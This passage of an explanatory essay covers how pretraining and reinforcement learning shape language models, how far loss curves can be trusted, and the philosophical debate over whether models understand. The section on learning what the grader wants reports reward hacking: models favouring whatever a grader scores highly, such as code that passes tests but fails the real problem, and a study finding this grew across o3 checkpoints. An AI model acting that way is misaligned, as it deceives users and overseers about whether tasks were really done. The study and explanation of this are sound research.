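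The two stages also depend on each other. Suppose a better base model raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. In the recipe with eight replies per problem, the share of groups with at least one success then rises from under 1 percent to 15 percent, so the model can start to learn through reinforcement learning from a problem that previously provided almost no training signal. There is then no single correct way to divide the final improvement between the stages. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes a similar division, in which pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This is a useful first approximation, though the results on combining ideas suggest that access can make a large difference to what a model achieves.

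### How far the loss figures can be trusted

Raschka finds it remarkable that the loss, which measures how well a model predicts one collection of code, correlates so closely with how often the model completes tasks. Chain of thought makes models much better at many tasks, but overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as saying that it doesn't lower the loss.

Changing how text is split into tokens can distort comparisons of average loss over time. Suppose a model's loss on a piece of code averages 0.9 per token over 400 tokens, for a total loss of 360. A new vocabulary with longer tokens divides the same code into 360 tokens. A new model that predicts the code equally well still has a total loss of 360, but its average is 1.0 per token. OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If it doesn't, some of the apparent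 standstill after GPT-4 could be an artefact of the new vocabulary.

Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI acknowledges having little unseen code for the test. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured the curve could explain its shape, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. According to oaoage, developers can also change the figure through the training data mixture or the test format. Each company also uses its own code. One can therefore compare the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not the values.

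Both curves plot loss against time, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against computation. 机器之心 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. That suggests that better methods and data contributed considerably, at least at Anthropic.

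### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen dispositions that pass@k curves don't show. Replies are scored by a grader, which may be a program, a reward model or another language model, and its standard never exactly matches what the developers or users want. Suppose the two agree on 95 of 100 training prompts. On the other five, a reply can score high without doing what the user asked, for example by giving code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the general problem. A model that always does what the user asked gets the full score on 95 prompts, five fewer than a model that always does what the grader rewards. The difference is small, but every update based on those five prompts pushes the model toward satisfying the grader rather than the user.

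Scores on the 95 prompts where the two dispositions agree can't show which one a model has learned, just as sums below 100 can't distinguish addition from a rule that keeps only the last two digits of the total. To find out, researchers need prompts where the response the grader scores highest isn't the one the user wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behavior it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

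Because all the versions came from the same run, differences in pretraining can't explain the trend. The result concerns one run without safety training, so we can't infer from it how strongly a released model would favour its grader. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning created the disposition from nothing. Pretraining text includes many examples of people writing what an examiner or employer wants to read, and a base model has to predict those too. Reinforcement learning may have made this behaviour more common by rewarding it whenever it appeared, just as it makes a rare correct solution more common.

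## What the training method shows about knowledge and understanding

A common objection to saying that language models know or understand things is that they only predict the next token. As a description of what the network outputs, this is accurate. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still uses it as a one-sentence definition of a large language model. But the objection needs several further steps. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

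- Training adjusts the model's weights only to improve next-token prediction.
- A system trained for one task learns to do only that task.
- So the model only predicts tokens.
- Predicting tokens requires no knowledge or understanding of what the text is about.
- So the model knows and understands nothing.

The probabilities of a base model trained on ordinary text are estimates of how texts in a corpus continue. This is no longer true of ChatGPT or Claude, because their developers also use reinforcement learning.

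*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that models are next-token predictors but recommends describing the whole system, including its tools. For example, GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, compared with 0 to 0.44 for models without such tools.

The last step of the argument also doesn't follow, because a system may use understanding to do a task that doesn't require it. A pupil can recite a multiplication table without understanding multiplication, but this doesn't show that everyone who gives the right product lacks understanding.

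### From a training objective to an ability

The phrase "only predicts tokens" reveals very little about what a model can output or how it computes that output. Translations, chess moves and proofs can all be written as tokens, and a table of memorised pairs, a set of heuristics and a general algorithm can all produce next-token probabilities.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a misconception that a simple training objective implies unsophisticated processing. Learning to do one thing may require learning another. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board without being trained to do so, because the board determines which moves are legal.

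*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect more than local word patterns. It proves that if some test can tell a model's text from real text, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced. A simple case shows why. Suppose that 90 percent of real couplets rhyme but only 60 percent of the model's do. Multiply the model's probability for every rhyming couplet by 0.9/0.6 and for every other couplet by 0.1/0.4. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the average loss per couplet falls by

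0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

The loss on a couplet is the sum of its next-token losses, so a model with a lower loss on couplets must also predict the next token better on average. Any detectable difference between a model's text and real text, including a faulty argument or a forgotten character, also means that its next-token predictions could be better. Training isn't guaranteed to find the improvement, and it didn't on the path-star task.

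Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to calling language models "just" next-token predictors. They ask why nobody calls these models "just number crunchers" when all they do is arithmetic, and answer that training adjusts the arithmetic to predict tokens, which gives it that function. By the same reasoning, later training to answer questions or give advice adds a further function. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after its makers added colours and moulds. By contrast, they consider WD-40 still a product for displacing water, because its makers never adapted the formula for its popular use as a lubricant.

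This argument depends on post-training, so it doesn't show that a base model is more than a next-token predictor. The WD-40 example also suggests a simpler reply to the original objection. WD-40 lubricates, whatever its makers designed it to do, and a model's abilities are likewise separate from its purpose.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction can't explain why models differ in what they do well. If one model answers questions about baseball well and another gives good baking advice, next-token prediction doesn't explain the difference, because both models do it. They draw a parallel with biology, where competition between genes can't explain everything about evolution. Some genes spread copies of themselves in ways that disrupt the rest of the genome, and explaining this requires looking at selection on both the gene and the genome. The two models also had different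 training data, but that alone doesn't explain what each model learned from its data or which new questions it can answer.

### A test from the mathematics of 2026

Work on matrix multiplication suggests that a model trained on existing text can produce a mathematical result that the text does not contain. Decades of research had shown that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes at most about n^2.37 operations, and many researchers expected that the exponent could eventually be lowered to 2. A model that repeated the most common expectation in its corpus would have answered 2, but in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the result. Outside researchers have since proved the faster method again, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in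 the proof checker Lean.

Even if the proof only recombines steps from earlier mathematics, we can't infer from this what a model is unable to do. Human proofs also build on earlier steps, and in that case recombination led to an answer that many experts did not expect.

OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow refutes the claim that a system built on next-token pretraining can't find anything new. It doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough, because such systems also learn by reinforcement learning and use a great deal of computation while they work. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The result is weaker evidence of originality because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his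 unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A much easier problem tests pretraining more directly. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that no model trained only to predict text could solve the problem. That was wrong, since GPT-J, also a base model, later solved most of Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition problems. But Bender and Koller's main argument is about meaning, not arithmetic.

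### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them:

M ⊆ E × I

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern something outside language. Under this definition, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. The paper argues that a model trained only on text has no way to learn this relation because it receives the expressions without the intents.

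"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. It illustrates this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said this about similar messages. But it couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. When a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply.

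More messages would not help, because they don't contain the missing information. Bender and Koller make the same point with a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown what any program does. They say it would be unfair to expect this model to run a program, because its training data lacks the information it would need.

The octopus thought experiment supports two claims that are easily confused. The first is that text alone doesn't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, which is hard to dispute for a system with no camera and no body. The second is that the octopus's replies will eventually show that it doesn't understand, because people keep talking about new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This prediction about behaviour assumes that the only alternative to grasping meaning is memorising replies. But Othello-GPT predicted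 the legal moves even on boards that no game could reach, so training on sequences can produce rules that work well beyond the examples.

Bender and Koller also accept that a model could learn aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, from records of successful communication, or from reading tests that specify how passages are related. They concede that the tests programmers include with their code could reveal what Java means, but only to a learner equipped to recognise them as tests. Many current assistants train on images, tool results and people's ratings, so their argument doesn't apply to these assistants in its original form. A defender could still say that any understanding such a model has comes from this additional material.

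They would not take good performance alone as proof of understanding. If a model trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as other systems, they would accept that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

### Meaning supplied by the reader

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a text can seem coherent because its reader makes sense of it. People interpret language by guessing what the writer believes and intends, and they do this automatically even when there is no writer. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. They call it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the output.

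Fluent but wrong output can cause harm whether or not a model has any understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues recount how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his post "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The output was fluent, so readers had no sign in the text that it was wrong. They also point out that there may be no person or organisation accountable for the truth of generated text.

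High test scores were weak evidence of understanding at the time. BERT, an early Google model, did well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the examples. It had apparently relied on words that tended to occur with the right answers.

The claim that generated text isn't based on any model of the world is now harder to defend. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) notes that probing experiments have weakened the view that models only correlate words blindly, because models learn internal representations of the world that affect their output. These representations don't give a model communicative intent, however, so the argument that models lack such intent still holds. Grzankowski and colleagues add that calling a model a "stochastic parrot" is different from calling it "just a next-token predictor", because a parrot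 mimics sounds without predicting words, while a system that predicts words might in principle use their meanings.

### Causal structure in text

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, gives a philosophical account of how prediction could teach a model more than which words occur together. In one example, the text "the English word 'dog' translates to the German" is followed by "Hund". Changing "German" to "French" makes the next word "chien", and changing "dog" to "cat" makes it "Katze", but changing "word" to "token" leaves it as "Hund". A model has a lower loss if it treats "German" and "dog" as relevant and ignores the change from "word" to "token". Pietsch compares this to an experiment in which someone flips one light switch at a time to find out which lamp it controls.

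This requires varied text. If all three words change together in the training data, the model can't learn which of them matters. Words that always occur together are ambiguous in the same way, so Pietsch expects a model to default to the simpler account that its architecture favours.

Pietsch argues that such training can also separate causes from mere correlations. Suppose that rain always makes streets wet, while raincoats coincide with wet streets 95 percent of the time. A model that predicts wet streets from rain makes no mistakes, so relying on raincoats would only increase its loss. But this works only when the text mentions whether it rained. If the text mentions only raincoats, a model that uses them to predict wet streets has a lower loss than one that ignores them, even though raincoats don't make streets wet. To learn what would happen if everyone put on raincoats on a dry day,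 a model needs texts that describe such cases or explain what makes streets wet.

Pietsch's paper offers a conceptual argument without experiments, and some results fit it poorly. When GPT-4 decoded ciphers, its accuracy depended on how likely the answer was as English, though that likelihood should not affect decoding. Pietsch attributes invented answers to a lack of data on the topic, but Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have encoded.

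### A machine that looks up every reply

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, uses a thought experiment to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side always responds sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that match everything said so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine could talk sensibly about anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

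*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows this.

Nobody could build Block's machine in practice. Block assumes roughly 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, so a conversation of 100 such sentences could take 10^1500 forms, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, but the practical limit matters for judging real systems. Even a corpus of trillions of tokens can hold only a tiny share of the possible conversations. If a model with limited memory responds sensibly to a wide range of new inputs, it must be doing more than looking up stored replies.

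Block also considers the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general ways to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a child's intelligence isn't its parents'. A trained network is closer to such a machine, since no programmer thought of its replies. But learning alone isn't enough, because some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but rarely answer questions about them. A reply that closely copies a passage in the corpus still reflects the intelligence of whoever wrote the passage.

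### A rulebook that nobody wrote

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980), who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese text and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. People outside call the symbols he receives a story and questions, and they call the rulebook the program. His answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

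Critics reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not know that the story was about a hamburger. Defenders of the systems reply can say that two systems would then share one brain, and that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other system fails to understand it. Searle thinks they are assuming what they need to prove.

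If the man in Searle's Chinese room ran a language model by hand, his rulebook would be a list of billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and he would multiply and add them instead of looking up symbols. A network with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, which would take him about 500 years at one operation per second. He could also train the model by hand, adjusting each number after every wrong prediction, without learning what any symbol meant.

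Searle would probably say that learning rules from data doesn't give a model understanding. His argument covers "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", and a network follows such principles both when it is trained and when it runs. He holds that understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, which a program doesn't have merely by running.

Training does change where the rules come from. An explanation of good answers now has to refer to the corpus, the training and whatever the weights encode, rather than to a programmer who understood Chinese and wrote down the right responses. This change matters for Block's question about whose intelligence an answer reflects, but not for Searle's.

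If Searle is right, a hand-written program fails to understand for the same reason a trained one does, so his argument doesn't support the objection that models lack understanding because of next-token training. His argument also sets no limit on what models can do. He assumes from the start that the man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so a model couldn't refute him by producing a new proof or scoring better on a test.

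### When to say that a model knows something

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, examines how we use the word "know". If Bob and a chatbot both say that Burundi is south of Rwanda, we might naturally say that both know it, but Bob can check a map, ask someone or argue about it, and he knows that he is telling another person something. A bare model only gives probabilities for words. The fact that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan does not object to saying that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does.

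Grzankowski and colleagues quote Shanahan as an example of the view that models are just next-token predictors. Shanahan (2024) rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explaining that his earlier paper warned about word use and did not claim that such systems can never have beliefs. In his view, the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a pot is full of water. As developers add images, web searches, code execution and eventually robot bodies, the word can be applied to these systems with fewer qualifications.

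We can choose how to describe what a model knows by checking how it got the information. If an assistant runs a test, sees it fail and changes its code, it is accurate to say the assistant "found out" that the code was wrong. "The weights encode the date" is more precise for a model that recalls a date without tools. People can still reasonably disagree about how many qualifications such descriptions need for a particular system.

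### Four claims and the evidence for each

Many disputes about understanding mix claims that require different evidence:

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It answers correctly | Scores on questions kept out of its training | Leaked questions, lucky guesses or faulty scoring |
| It will answer correctly on new kinds of input | Tests that change one thing deliberately, such as longer numbers or unexpected detours | New questions that closely resemble the training data |
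| It uses a particular procedure | Interventions whose effects fit that procedure and not its rivals | The model's own explanation, which may describe how people do the task |
| It understands | A definition of understanding, and evidence for whatever the definition requires | Fluent text that a reader finds meaningful |

Evidence for one claim about what a model knows can support or weaken another claim without settling it. For example, a model may solve every test problem with a method that fails on longer problems. A model may also have a largely correct map of Manhattan and still make illegal turns because it has lost track of its position.

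Whether a language model understands depends largely on how understanding is defined. Bender and Koller require a connection to communicative intents, Searle requires the causal powers of a brain, and Block requires a richness of internal processing that he admits he can't fully specify. Experiments on a model's activations provide direct evidence about Block's condition but much less about Bender and Koller's. Searle would not accept any of this evidence as decisive.

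In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner argue that the success of these models challenges several long-held assumptions about neural networks, but that judging the models' abilities requires further empirical study of their internal mechanisms.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes a definition of understanding that researchers could measure, which is the degree to which a model's probabilities for related questions are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent probability that a bridge opened before 1950 and, when asked separately, a 50 percent probability that it opened in 1950 or later. Someone who paid 0.70 and 0.50 for bets that each return 1 if correct would spend 1.20 and get back 1, whenever the bridge opened. Existing models often violate such basic rules of probability. Checking every combination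 of statements is computationally too hard in general, so by this definition any real system, including a person, understands only to some degree.

The definition makes part of the dispute measurable, but it wouldn't satisfy Block. Programmers could fill his machine with answers whose probabilities fit together perfectly, and he would still say that it had no intelligence.
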